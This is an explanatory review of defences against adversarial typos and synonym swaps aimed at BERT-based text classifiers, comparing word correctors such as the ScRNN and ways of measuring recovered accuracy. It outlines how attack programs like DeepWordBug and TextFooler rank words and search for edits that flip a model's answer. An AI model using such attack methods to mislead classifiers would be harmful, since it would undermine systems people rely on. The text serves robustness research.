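# Domain-specific and domain-agnostic defences against adversarial text perturbations in language models

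## Text perturbations, defences and how recovery is measured

An adversarial text perturbation is a small change to a text, such as a typo or a synonym, that changes a language model's answer but not how people understand the text. Spammers have long misspelled the words that trigger mail filters while keeping their messages legible. In the late 2010s, researchers began to write programs that find such changes, and others built defences meant to undo them.

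A domain-specific defence learns from the same kind of text as it protects, such as film reviews or science sentences, which each have their own vocabulary and word frequencies. Developers build a domain-agnostic defence once, without such text, and use it in many domains. Fitting a defence to one domain should help it recognise that domain's words but make it less effective when the text changes. Experiments are needed to measure the size of both effects. Most direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2023 and test defences for classifiers built on BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018, which researchers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) for a particular task.

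### Typos and synonyms

Character-level attacks misspell words. A swap turns "beautiful" into "beuatiful", a drop turns "downbeat" into "dwnbeat", an add turns "film" into "filpm", and a neighbouring-key edit turns "film" into "fikm". *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) allowed these four edits only on inner letters and excluded very short words, because psycholinguistic work suggests that readers cope with jumbled letters if the first and last stay in place. When people read 50 attacked film reviews that had fooled a classifier, they still recognised the original sentiment in 48.

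Word-level attacks replace a word with a near-synonym, such as "place" with "spot". Every word is still spelled correctly, so a spellchecker can't detect the change. But the replacement can alter the meaning. If a model must decide whether "a kid is running" follows from another sentence, changing "kid" to "girl" may change the correct answer. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had human judges label original and altered texts. The labels agreed for 92% of film-review sentences but only 85% of sentence pairs like the one above. Some of that shortfall is ordinary disagreement between judges. Still, a defence against synonym attacks probably cannot recover all the lost accuracy, because some of the model's changed answers were correct.

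Two black-box attack programs are common in this literature. Both query the classifier and use its scores, but have no access to its internals. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, DeepWordBug, which edits characters. It scores each word's importance, for example by replacing the word with an "unknown" token and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. It then misspells the highest-scoring words until it reaches a fixed limit on edits.

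TextFooler, developed by Jin and colleagues, replaces whole words. It ranks each word's importance by how much deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Starting with the most important word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic measure of similarity. If any remaining candidates change the classifier's answer, the program uses the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

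### What a typo does to the input

Most language models read text as tokens rather than individual letters. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model has learned a vector of numbers for each one. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokenisers as compressors that give common words their own tokens and split rarer words into pieces (subwords). Misspelled words are usually rare enough to be split. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", so in an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020) the tokeniser repeatedly takes the longest match from the left and produces "nat", "ue" and "e". "Nat" has its own meaning, unrelated to nature. Other typos do less harm. "Robustnesss", an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), keeps the tokens "robust" and "ness" and only gains an "s".

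Older word-level models mapped every word outside their dictionary to a single "unknown" token. Subword models such as BERT keep some fragments of the word, but Pruthi and colleagues found that BERT was more vulnerable to misspellings than a word-level network. On film-review sentiment, one well-chosen edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points and the word-level network's by 20.6 points, leaving BERT the less accurate of the two. The researchers attribute this to the number of variants an attacker can try, since a word-level model maps nearly all misspellings of a word to the same token, whereas each is a new input to BERT.

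Larger models are still vulnerable to text perturbations. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mistyped one word in ten with a neighbouring key. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with extended reasoning switched on. Fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt but break no words, barely affected the smaller open models in the same experiments. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers and to 56.9% with swapped letters.

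Other evidence points to the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers, and the model that works on raw bytes was substantially more robust than those with standard subword vocabularies. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that language models generally do better on inputs in which the tokeniser splits no natural words, though the words it splits are also rarer and may be harder for that reason alone.

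### Where a defence sits and what it carries over to

A defence can be a corrector that tries to restore the original text before the input reaches the protected model, without changing the model itself.

A defence can also change the input encoding. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that could turn into the same typo and replaces every member of a group, misspelled or not, with one representative word. Many versions of a sentence then reach the model as the same input, but the encoding also merges some distinct words. The method also requires fine-tuning the model on the encoded text.

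A defence can also change the model's weights, as adversarial training does by adding attacked texts to the training set. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) group defences by method rather than by where they act. Their categories are adversarial training, perturbation control, and certification, which guarantees robustness within stated limits.

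The place affects how easily a defence moves. A corrector outputs ordinary text, so any model can take it, while new weights protect only the model that has them. But "moves" can mean several things, and papers that call a defence general, reusable or task-agnostic often run them together. There are four to keep apart:

- Across domains: the same defence works on film reviews and on news.
- Across tasks: it works whether the model judges sentiment or decides if one sentence follows from another.
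- Across protected models: it works with BERT and with some other classifier behind it.
- Across attack types: it works against typos and against synonyms.

A defence can be general in one way but not in others. Pruthi and colleagues call their corrector (a ScRNN, a network that ignores the order of a word's inner letters) task-agnostic, and it works in front of several different classifiers. But they trained it on film reviews and retrained it for a paraphrase task. Jones and colleagues describe the same corrector as trained once and reused across tasks, but for their own comparison they trained one on each task's data. Their encoding is more reusable, since a single version serves six tasks. However, that version covers only typos of one edit per word, and they built another for words with thoroughly scrambled inner letters. Neither defence is built to detect word substitutions such as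 "spot" for "place".

The benchmarks in common use differ in domain, in task, or in both.

| Benchmark | Text | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews | Positive or negative |
| MRPC | Pairs of sentences from news | Whether they are paraphrases |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences derived from image captions | Whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither |
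| MNLI | Pairs from transcribed speech, fiction, government reports and other genres | The same three-way choice |
| SciTail | Statements made from science exam questions, paired with sentences mostly from the web | Whether the statement follows from the sentence |
| AG News | News titles and descriptions | World, sports, business, or science and technology |
| GLUE | A collection of nine language tasks, including SST-2, MRPC and MNLI | Depends on the task |

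Moving a defence from MR to SST-2 barely changes the domain, because both datasets take their sentences from the same collection of review excerpts. Moving from SNLI to MNLI changes the domain but keeps the task. Moving from SST-2 to MRPC changes both, so a drop in accuracy could be due to either or both.

### Recovery, and how hard the attack tried

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered text, and attacked accuracy its accuracy on altered text. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that a defence wins back:

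recovery = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked)

Here "defended" is the accuracy on attacked text with the defence in place, and the other two figures are for the model without it. In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores 90 on clean text and 50 under attack, and a defence brings it back to 80. The attack lowered accuracy by 40 points and the defence restored 30 of them, so recovery is 30/40, or 75%.

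The recovery ratio doesn't account for accuracy lost on unaltered text. Suppose the same defence also miscorrects ordinary words, so that accuracy on unaltered text drops from 90% to 84%. Recovery is still 75%, but for a user who rarely meets an attack, accuracy is six points lower on nearly all inputs. Evaluations therefore need to report the defended system's accuracy on unaltered text alongside the recovery figure.

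The ratio is also unreliable when the attack does little damage. Zhu and colleagues, who use the same formula for repairs inside a model, warn that its variance grows as the gap between clean and attacked accuracy narrows. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, random misspellings lowered a classifier's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 89.3%. A defence that then raised accuracy by half a point, or 38 of the 7,600 test articles, would have a recovery of 42%, and one that lowered it by the same amount would have a recovery of −42%.

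Attacks that search more thoroughly for a model's weaknesses do more damage. The mildest attacks make random edits. Most misspellings in published experiments are synthetic, as *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes, so even the results from random edits are only indirect evidence about the typos people make.

Edits found by searching against the undefended model damage it far more than random edits do. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0 to 11.5, but when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3. DeepWordBug shows an even wider gap on AG News, with accuracy of 21.3 under its best scoring rule and 89.3 under random edits. The DeepWordBug comparison deserves some caution because 30 edits is hardly a small change to articles that average about 41 words, and it is surprising that so many random edits lowered accuracy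 by only about one point.

Texts that fool one model may not fool another, which can make a defence look more effective than it is. Jin and colleagues altered full-length film reviews until an older type of network misclassified them, but BERT still classified 87.9% of the altered reviews correctly. When TextFooler searched against BERT directly, the figure was 13.6%. On SNLI the altered texts transferred much better, leaving BERT's accuracy at 59.3% to 67.7%. Adding a defence in effect produces a different model, so if the attacked texts were prepared before the defence was added, the recovered accuracy may reflect a similar failure to transfer. An adaptive attack avoids this problem by searching against the whole system, including the defence.

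Even an adaptive search can miss a version of a text that the system gets wrong. Exact worst-case accuracy counts a text as correct only if the system answers correctly on every permitted version of it. There are usually too many versions to check. With one edit allowed per word, Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". Their encoding maps so many versions to the same input that they could calculate exact worst-case accuracy for their own system. Averaged over six GLUE tasks, its accuracy was 73.4 under an adaptive search and 71.3 in the exact worst case. For most defences, only accuracy under an adaptive search is available, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and may exceed it by an unknown amount.

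This order of severity assumes that the permitted edits stay the same, and allowing more of them can change it. In *Adv-BERT*, for example, one typo in the word to which BERT was most sensitive reduced accuracy on SST, the parent dataset of SST-2, to 69.0%. One typo in a random word reduced it only to 86.1%, but ten typos in random words reduced it to 39.3%. From seven typos on, random placement did more harm than the sensitivity rule, which suggests that the rule only roughly estimated which words would do the most harm.

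Recovery figures from different attacks can't be ranked against each other, because a stronger attack can raise or lower the figure. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attacked the same classifiers with their own word-replacement search and with an earlier one called BAE. In their best case, a clean accuracy of 76.8% fell to 5.8% under the new search and to 27.6% under BAE, though the new search generally changed almost twice as many words. A defence that kept this classifier at 60% accuracy under both attacks would have a recovery of 76% against the new search and 66% against BAE, only because the new search lowered the undefended model's accuracy further. A weak attack can also make a defence look better than it is, by never finding the inputs on which the defence fails. Two recovery figures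 are comparable when the protected model, the test texts, the permitted edits and the search are the same, and few pairs of papers meet that condition.

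## A word corrector trained on film reviews with a broader fallback

Pruthi and colleagues trained a word corrector on film reviews, the same kind of text it was meant to protect. For words outside its vocabulary, it could fall back on a second corrector trained on a larger collection. They tested each corrector alone and both together, measuring how many words came out wrong and how well a classifier that read the corrected text withstood an attack. The versions ranked differently on the two measures.

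### From letters to a word

The corrector is a ScRNN, short for semi-character recurrent neural network. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, designed it to imitate the way people read jumbled words. It converts each word into three sets of counts:

1. The first set marks the word's first letter.
2. The second counts the inner letters and discards their order.
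3. The third marks the last letter.

Pruthi and colleagues' version distinguishes 66 characters, so every word becomes 3 × 66 = 198 numbers, however long it is.

| Word | First | Inner letters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| downbeat | d | a, b, e, n, o, w | t |
| dwnbeat | d | a, b, e, n, w | t |

"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same encoding, so every later step treats them identically. The same holds for any other reordering of the inner letters. Dropping a letter only lowers one count in the encoding. Adding a letter raises one count wherever the letter goes, so "filpm" and "fiplm" also have the same encoding.

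The 198 numbers then enter a BiLSTM, a network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Its output for each word can therefore depend on the words on either side. A final layer assigns a probability to every entry on a fixed word list, and the corrector outputs the most probable entry. To train the corrector, Pruthi and colleagues misspelled the words in film reviews and adjusted the network to return the originals. This requires only text, not sentiment labels.

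Because the encoding ignores letter order, "there" and "three" look the same to the network, as do "form" and "from", and it can distinguish them only by context. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that most of their network's errors, apart from mistakes with capital letters, came from such pairs. Dropped letters also create ambiguity, because "mss" could have been "mess", "mass" or "miss". The network restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters and 96.70% of words with an added letter, but only 85.74% of words with a dropped one. Enchant, a widely used spellchecker, restored 57.15%, 88.54% and 37.01% respectively.

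The corrector also needs little memory. Sakaguchi and colleagues shrank the network from 650 internal units to 50, and the smaller version took up about 2 MB and still restored 98.48% of jumbled words. Pruthi and colleagues also used 50 units.

### Three fallbacks for an unknown word

The corrector's weak point is its word list, which has 10,000 words, while the 8,544 SST reviews it was trained on contain more than 16,000 different words. Sakaguchi and colleagues scored their network only on words from its list, and Pruthi and colleagues object that a corrector could get 100% on such a test by knowing a few words and ignoring all others. An attacker can choose rare words on purpose. The corrector cannot output a word missing from its list (an out-of-vocabulary word), even if the word arrives correctly spelled. It learns to output an "unknown" marker instead, and something else has to decide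 what the classifier receives.

Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks:

- Pass-through keeps the word exactly as it arrived.
- The neutral word replaces it with "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones and so should not push the classifier either way.
- The background model is a second ScRNN, trained on 54,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, with a list of 78,470 words.

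Suppose a review mentions "Kurosawa", which is not on the short list, and an attacker changes it to "Kuroswaa". Pass-through sends "Kuroswaa" to the classifier. The neutral fallback sends "a", as it would have without the attack. The background model can send "Kurosawa" if the name is on its longer list, but it may send another word with similar letters.

### Word errors

To measure word accuracy, the researchers misspelled every word of four letters or more in the test reviews, except very common function words. They picked one of the four edit types at random for each. The table shows the number of wrong words per hundred after correction. After the Deadline is an open-source spellchecker, the best free one they found.

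| Corrector | Wrong words per 100 |
|---|---|
| After the Deadline | 11.2 |
| Trained on SST, neutral word | 10.6 |
| Trained on SST, pass-through | 10.2 |
| Trained on IMDB only | 8.7 |
| Trained on SST, IMDB model as fallback | 6.9 |

Pruthi and colleagues recommend the combination in the last row because the background model is less accurate by itself. The background model alone still beats the SST corrector with either of the simpler fallbacks. Much of this advantage comes from coverage, since 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews, so the SST corrector could not have learned them.

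The figures allow a rough estimate of what each kind of training contributes. If the SST corrector with pass-through gets every unseen word wrong, and passes only those words to the background model in the combined system, it makes about 5 errors per hundred words on the vocabulary it knows (10.2 − 5.25). The combined system keeps those 5 errors and adds about 2 from the background model on unseen words, for a total of 6.9. If the background model makes the same 2 errors when it works alone, its other 6.7 or so fall on words that the SST corrector knows. The SST corrector therefore makes perhaps 2 fewer errors than the background model on familiar words, but this advantage is smaller than its disadvantage on unseen words.

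The assumptions are not exactly true. For example, the SST corrector also returns "unknown" for some words that it saw in training but that are not in its 10,000-word list. It's also unclear why the broader model does worse on familiar words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that it has to choose among many more words and that words have different frequencies in its training text. Only the second reason relates to domain. An IMDB corrector with a 10,000-word list would have helped separate the two, but they do not report one.

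### BERT behind the corrector

The researchers allowed the attack on the classifier one or two edits per review. With one edit, the program tries every permitted change until the classifier's answer flips, so the resulting score is the exact worst case under the attack's rules. With two edits, it keeps the edit that lowered the classifier's confidence most and then tries every edit on the remaining words. This can miss a more damaging pair, so those scores are upper bounds on the worst-case score. When a defence is in place, the search runs against the corrector and the classifier together.

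The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST when all four edit types are allowed. The recovery columns apply the formula from the previous section to these scores.

| Defence | Clean | One edit | Recovery | Two edits | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | – | 24.6 | – |
| Data augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | −11% | 15.8 | −13% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 3% | 20.2 | −7% |
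| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 48% | 55.0 | 46% |
| ScRNN, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 50% | 58.5 | 52% |
| ScRNN, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 61% | 67.5 | 65% |
| ScRNN, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 66% | 68.0 | 66% |

Two of these defences change BERT itself. For data augmentation, the researchers doubled the training set by adding randomly misspelled copies, then fine-tuned BERT on it. For adversarial training, they repeatedly collected misspelled reviews that the current version of BERT misclassified and fine-tuned it on them, until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. Neither defence helped much, and under two edits BERT did worse with either one than with no defence. BERT fitted the attacked training examples well but did not generalise to misspellings of other words in the test reviews. Pruthi and colleagues think the corrector does better because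 its training signal is more direct, giving the correct word for every misspelling, while BERT gets a single positive or negative label for the whole review.

After the Deadline is the only defence in the table that the researchers did not train on film reviews. Under one edit, it recovers almost as much accuracy as the SST corrector with pass-through. On neighbouring-key edits, its 80.0% accuracy beats every version of the ScRNN, the best of which reaches 78.8%. Training on the domain alone therefore did not put the new corrector far ahead of a general spellchecker. The fallback made a bigger difference, since replacing unknown words with "a" instead of passing them through raised accuracy by seven points.

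Pruthi and colleagues report in the published abstract that their method cuts word errors by 32% and that their defence restores BERT to 75% accuracy, but no single version of the corrector achieved both. The background model produced the 32% reduction, from 10.2 to 6.9 wrong words, while the 75% came from using the neutral word.

They also write that their defences recover over 76% of the original accuracy for all four types of classifier they tested. They calculate this by dividing defended accuracy by clean accuracy, so the figure includes accuracy that was never lost to the attack. One classifier, which looks up whole words in a dictionary, scored 79.2% on clean text, 58.6% under one edit and 63.2% with the neutral fallback. By the researchers' measure it kept 80% of its accuracy, but the fallback restored only 22% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The share restored was 60% for a classifier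 that reads single characters and 21% for one that uses both words and characters.

Small differences in the table may also be noise. The attacked scores for the four correctors are all multiples of half a point, as a test on 200 reviews would produce. The code that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) released as *Combating Adversarial Misspellings* has an option for a test of exactly that size. If they used it here, the two-point gap between the neutral word and the background model under one edit is a difference of four reviews, and the half-point gap under two edits is a difference of one. The attacked scores without a corrector do not fit this pattern and probably come from a larger sample, which would make the recovery figures approximate too.

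### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

Falling back to the background model produced about a third fewer word errors than falling back to the neutral word (6.9 against 10.6 per hundred), but BERT was slightly less accurate with it. The samples are so small that the BERT result alone would prove little. But Pruthi and colleagues ran the same comparison on four classifiers, for each edit type separately and for all types mixed, and the neutral word did better in 18 of the 20 one-edit comparisons. Many of these comparisons share the same reviews and correctors, so they are not independent, but their direction is consistent.

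The explanation that the researchers offer is a property they call sensitivity. They take a sentence, choose one word at random, and make every permitted misspelling of it. They pass all the resulting versions through the corrector and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

sensitivity = average over sentences of (distinct inputs reaching the classifier / versions tried)

"Beautiful" has six possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters. All six have the same encoding, so the corrector produces one output for all of them, and sensitivity for this word is 1/6, or about 17%. If "beautiful" were missing from the word list, the six misspellings would reach BERT as six different inputs with pass-through, for a sensitivity of 100%. With the neutral word, they would all become "a", and sensitivity would again be 1/6.

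The lowest possible sensitivity depends on how many misspellings a word can have. Adding a letter to "beautiful" gives around 200 versions, and a corrector that mapped them all to one word would have a sensitivity of about 0.5%. Swaps give fewer versions, so the neutral word's average sensitivity is higher for swaps (17.5%) than for additions (0.8%), even though it protects completely against swaps. The encoding and the fallback both ignore the order of the inner letters, so BERT's accuracy with this fallback is 88.3% with zero, one or two swaps.

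Sensitivity can be compared between fallbacks when the edits are the same. These are the figures for all edit types mixed, with BERT's accuracy under one edit:

| Fallback | Wrong words per 100 | Sensitivity | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3% | 68.0 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7% | 73.0 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3% | 75.0 |

Pass-through and the neutral word make nearly the same number of errors, so the seven-point gap between them can hardly be due to word accuracy. They differ in how many inputs the attacker can produce. Word error rate is an average over random misspellings, but the attacker needs only one misspelling that works. If an attacker adds different letters to a rare word, the background model may return the right word for most of the misspellings and a different wrong word for each of the rest, and each wrong word is another chance to flip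 the answer. The neutral word always loses the original, but it gives the attacker only one outcome to exploit.

The conflict is sharper for the word-level classifier, which was more accurate under attack with pass-through (63.2%) than with the background model (59.6%), even though pass-through leaves more words wrong. Most misspellings left uncorrected reach this classifier as the same "unknown" token. The background model turns some of them into real words, which the classifier then uses as evidence. Sensitivity for this classifier is 11.3% with pass-through and 13.1% with the background model.

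Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a corrector useful, since one that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity and leave nothing to classify. The measure also counts a harmless wrong word the same as one that reverses the meaning of the review. Three fallbacks are too few to show how many extra word errors are worth accepting for a given drop in sensitivity. Pruthi and colleagues conclude only that sensitivity mattered more than word error rate among the correctors they tested, all of which had fairly low error rates.

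### News text and the cost of deleting names

The researchers repeated the BERT experiment on 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, the news paraphrase benchmark.

| Defence | Clean | One edit | Recovery | Two edits | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | – | 31.0 | – |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 54% | 61.6 | 53% |
| ScRNN, pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 84% | 81.5 | 87% |
| ScRNN, neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 78% | 82.5 | 89% |

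Here the neutral word lowers clean accuracy by five points, or ten of the 200 pairs. News is full of names, and many are missing from the corrector's list, so the neutral fallback replaces them with "a" even when they are spelled correctly. Two news sentences that differ only in who did something are not paraphrases, but they look the same once both names are replaced. Losing names matters less in film reviews, because a review usually stays positive or negative without the director's name.

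The better fallback therefore depends on the text and the task. On MRPC, pass-through is more accurate than the neutral word on clean text and under one edit. Under two edits, the neutral word is one point more accurate, but because it is five points less accurate on clean text, it would be better overall only if more than about 83% of inputs were attacked. On SST under one edit, the threshold is about 18%. These thresholds are simple arithmetic on small samples, but they are far apart. A developer who chose the neutral word because of the film-review results would have made the wrong choice for news.

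The ScRNN's advantage over the general spellchecker is also much larger on MRPC. With pass-through, the ScRNN recovers 84% under one edit and After the Deadline 54%, compared with 50% and 48% on film reviews. The two programs differ in both design and training text, so the experiment cannot show whether training on the domain explains the advantage.

### How far the defence carries over

Pruthi and colleagues' claim of generality holds across classifiers. A corrector trained on SST worked in front of BERT and three older networks without modification, although it helped some much more than others.

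They did not test reuse across tasks. They retrained the corrector for MRPC, so the paper doesn't show how one trained on film reviews handles news. They also didn't train a background model for MRPC, because the simpler fallbacks already worked well, so the combination of a narrow corrector with a broader one has results only on film reviews. The broader corrector was itself trained on a larger set of film reviews, IMDB, which has more words than SST and probably a somewhat different style, but shares the vocabulary of actors, plots and directors. The experiment therefore shows that more text of a similar kind fills gaps in a small word list, but not how a corrector trained on unrelated text would do.

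They released the corrector trained on SST for general use. Their demonstration turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed", another phrase from a film review. *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later placed an ScRNN in front of a multi-task model.

The defence is also well matched to its attack. The corrector learned from the same four edits that the attacker may use, and its encoding relies on the first and last letters, which the attacker may not change. Both the encoding and the limit on the attacker come from research on how people read jumbled words. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the corrector's protection held mainly under these 2019 limits on which letters may change. The limit of one or two edits per review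 also matters, as the defence's score fell much further when Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word.

Real misspellings also differ from random edits. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, measured how much this matters, using about 63,000 sentences by learners of English with nearly 70,000 spelling mistakes. A semi-character network trained on random inner-letter edits, similar to those used in 2019, corrected 64.2% of the misspelled words. The same kind of network corrected 76.0% after training on errors modelled on real ones from lists of common misspellings and a search engine's logs.

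### A broader corpus first, film reviews second

NeuSpell also comes closer to testing a broad corpus. Jayanthi and colleagues trained a corrector with a 100,000-word vocabulary on 1.6 million sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large general-purpose collection. They also gave it word vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence. They then fine-tuned it on SST with the 2019 edits and compared it with the 2019 corrector, using pass-through for both. They tested the three older classifiers but not BERT.

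| Classifier reads | Corrector | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2019 | 79.3 | 63.2 | 52.4 |
| Words | NeuSpell | 79.6 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| Characters | 2019 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 39.8 |
| Characters | NeuSpell | 70.9 | 51.5 | 41.0 |
| Both | 2019 | 80.1 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Both | NeuSpell | 80.6 | 64.0 | 54.5 |

Clean accuracy rose slightly for all three classifiers. Gains under attack were uneven, and the newer corrector did worse in two of the six comparisons. For the classifier that reads characters, changing the fallback helped far more than the larger corpus and the word vectors did. With the neutral word as its fallback, the 2019 corrector had already reached 55.2% under one edit and 48.4% under two.

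Jayanthi and colleagues did not test the corrector against this attack before fine-tuning it on film reviews. That version would have been domain-agnostic, and its score would have shown how much of the protection depended on training on film reviews. The new corrector also differs from the old one in its corpus, its word list and its use of ELMo, so its gains can't be credited to the broader text alone.

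## A corrector for a multi-task model: mixed-task pretraining and fine-tuning

In his preprint *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks*, Kashyap Murali proposed a corrector that is pretrained on many tasks at once and then fine-tuned on the target task. His results come from a simpler system, a ScRNN corrector trained on neither of the two domains it protected. Pruthi and colleagues had left open how well a corrector works on text unlike its training text, and Murali's results bear on that question.

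### One encoder for nine tasks

The proposed corrector is trained in the same way as the model it protects, MT-DNN (Multi-Task Deep Neural Network). Liu, He and colleagues (2019) built MT-DNN from BERT in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*. Researchers usually fine-tune a separate copy of BERT for each task, but in MT-DNN all tasks share one copy, the encoder, which turns text into vectors. Each task adds a small output layer that turns these vectors into an answer, such as a label or a similarity score.

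Training has three stages:

1. The encoder starts from the published BERT weights, which Google trained on unlabelled text.
2. The training program shuffles small batches from all nine GLUE tasks. For each batch, it computes a loss (a measure of error) that suits the task, then adjusts the shared encoder and that task's output layer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the resulting model on a single task.

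For a choice between labels, the loss is −log P(correct label | text). For a similarity score, it is the squared difference between the predicted and the human score. In either case, each batch moves the weights Θ a small step ε in the direction that lowers the loss L:

Θ ← Θ − ε∇L(Θ)

Every batch updates the encoder, so training approximately minimises the sum of all nine losses. This makes it harder for the encoder to overfit any one task.

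The tasks with little training data gained the most. In both RTE and MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE has 2,500 training examples and MNLI has 393,000. Accuracy on RTE rose from 70.1% with BERT to 81.4% with MT-DNN, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 86.7%. Fine-tuning, the last stage, mattered most for CoLA, a task unlike the others, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. MT-DNN scored 58.9 on CoLA without fine-tuning, below BERT's 60.5, and 62.5 with it.

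SNLI and SciTail are not part of GLUE, so Liu and colleagues used them to measure how well the model adapts to new data. After fine-tuning on only 23 SciTail examples, MT-DNN reached 81.9% and BERT 51.2%. With all 23,596 examples, the gap shrank to 1.4 points (95.7% against 94.3%). Multi-task training was therefore most useful when examples from the new domain were scarce, which is a good reason to try it on a corrector too. Murali then examined whether MT-DNN withstands adversarial attacks, a question Liu and colleagues had left open.

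### The proposal and the experiment

Murali proposed pretraining the corrector on a combination of tasks, as Liu and colleagues did with MT-DNN, and then fine-tuning it for the target task. He gives few details, but a developer could misspell words in GLUE's training sentences and train the ScRNN to restore them.

A mixed-task corrector is only loosely analogous to MT-DNN. MT-DNN's encoder learns from tasks with several kinds of answers, whereas a corrector always learns to return the original word, so mixing tasks only mixes the domains of its training text. The mix would also be uneven, because MNLI and QQP (a collection of question pairs) supply about four fifths of GLUE's training examples.

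The experiment did not include this mixed training. Murali reports training the ScRNN on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text drawn largely from the Wall Street Journal, after adding synthetic misspellings to the text. He describes fine-tuning only for MT-DNN, and in his conclusion he lists domain-specific fine-tuning of the corrector as a future improvement. The corrector's settings, including 650 internal units and a 10,000-word list, match those Sakaguchi and colleagues used for the original ScRNN.

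The corrector Murali tested was therefore domain-agnostic, as the preprint's title suggests. He called the defence "domain adaptable" in the abstract of the first version, from December 2019. In the January 2020 version, he changed this to "domain agnostic" and added a description of the attack. The title and results are the same in both versions.

In both abstracts, Murali also contrasts his defence with general-purpose defences and off-the-shelf spellcheckers, but a ScRNN trained on newspaper text is itself a general-purpose defence. His results table covers only BERT, MT-DNN, and MT-DNN with the ScRNN, so there is no evidence that the ScRNN did better than a spellchecker on these benchmarks.

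### Random swaps in captions and science sentences

The attack swaps two neighbouring characters at a random position, once or twice per example. The table shows accuracy on both benchmarks, with recovery calculated from MT-DNN's scores.

| Benchmark | System | Clean | One swap | Recovery | Two swaps | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 90.5 | 59.2 | – | 39.9 | – |
| SNLI | MT-DNN | 91.6 | 54.96 | – | 49.55 | – |
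| SNLI | MT-DNN with ScRNN | 91.5 | 87.4 | 89% | 86.3 | 87% |
| SciTail | BERT | 93.5 | 63.5 | – | 43.6 | – |
| SciTail | MT-DNN | 95.0 | 78.83 | – | 62.76 | – |
| SciTail | MT-DNN with ScRNN | 94.7 | 89.5 | 66% | 88.7 | 80% |

The corrector restored most of the lost accuracy in both domains, although it was trained on newspaper text. On unaltered text, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on SNLI and 0.3 on SciTail.

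With the corrector in place, one swap lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on SNLI and 5.2 on SciTail, and two swaps lowered it by 5.2 and 6.0. Recovery after one swap is much lower on SciTail because a single swap lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 16 points there, compared with 37 on SNLI. The gap in recovery therefore exaggerates the difference between the domains.

Murali did not train a corrector on SNLI or SciTail for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the remaining loss a domain-specific corrector or the proposed fine-tuning would have removed. Other researchers later measured the effect of adding task training to general pretraining in a defence that rewrites text.

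### Whether MT-DNN resists typos better than BERT

Murali concludes that MT-DNN is inherently more resilient than BERT because it learned from many tasks. Three of his four comparisons support this. The table shows how many points each undefended model lost.

| Attack | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, one swap | 31.3 | 36.6 |
| SNLI, two swaps | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| SciTail, one swap | 30.0 | 16.2 |
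| SciTail, two swaps | 49.9 | 32.2 |

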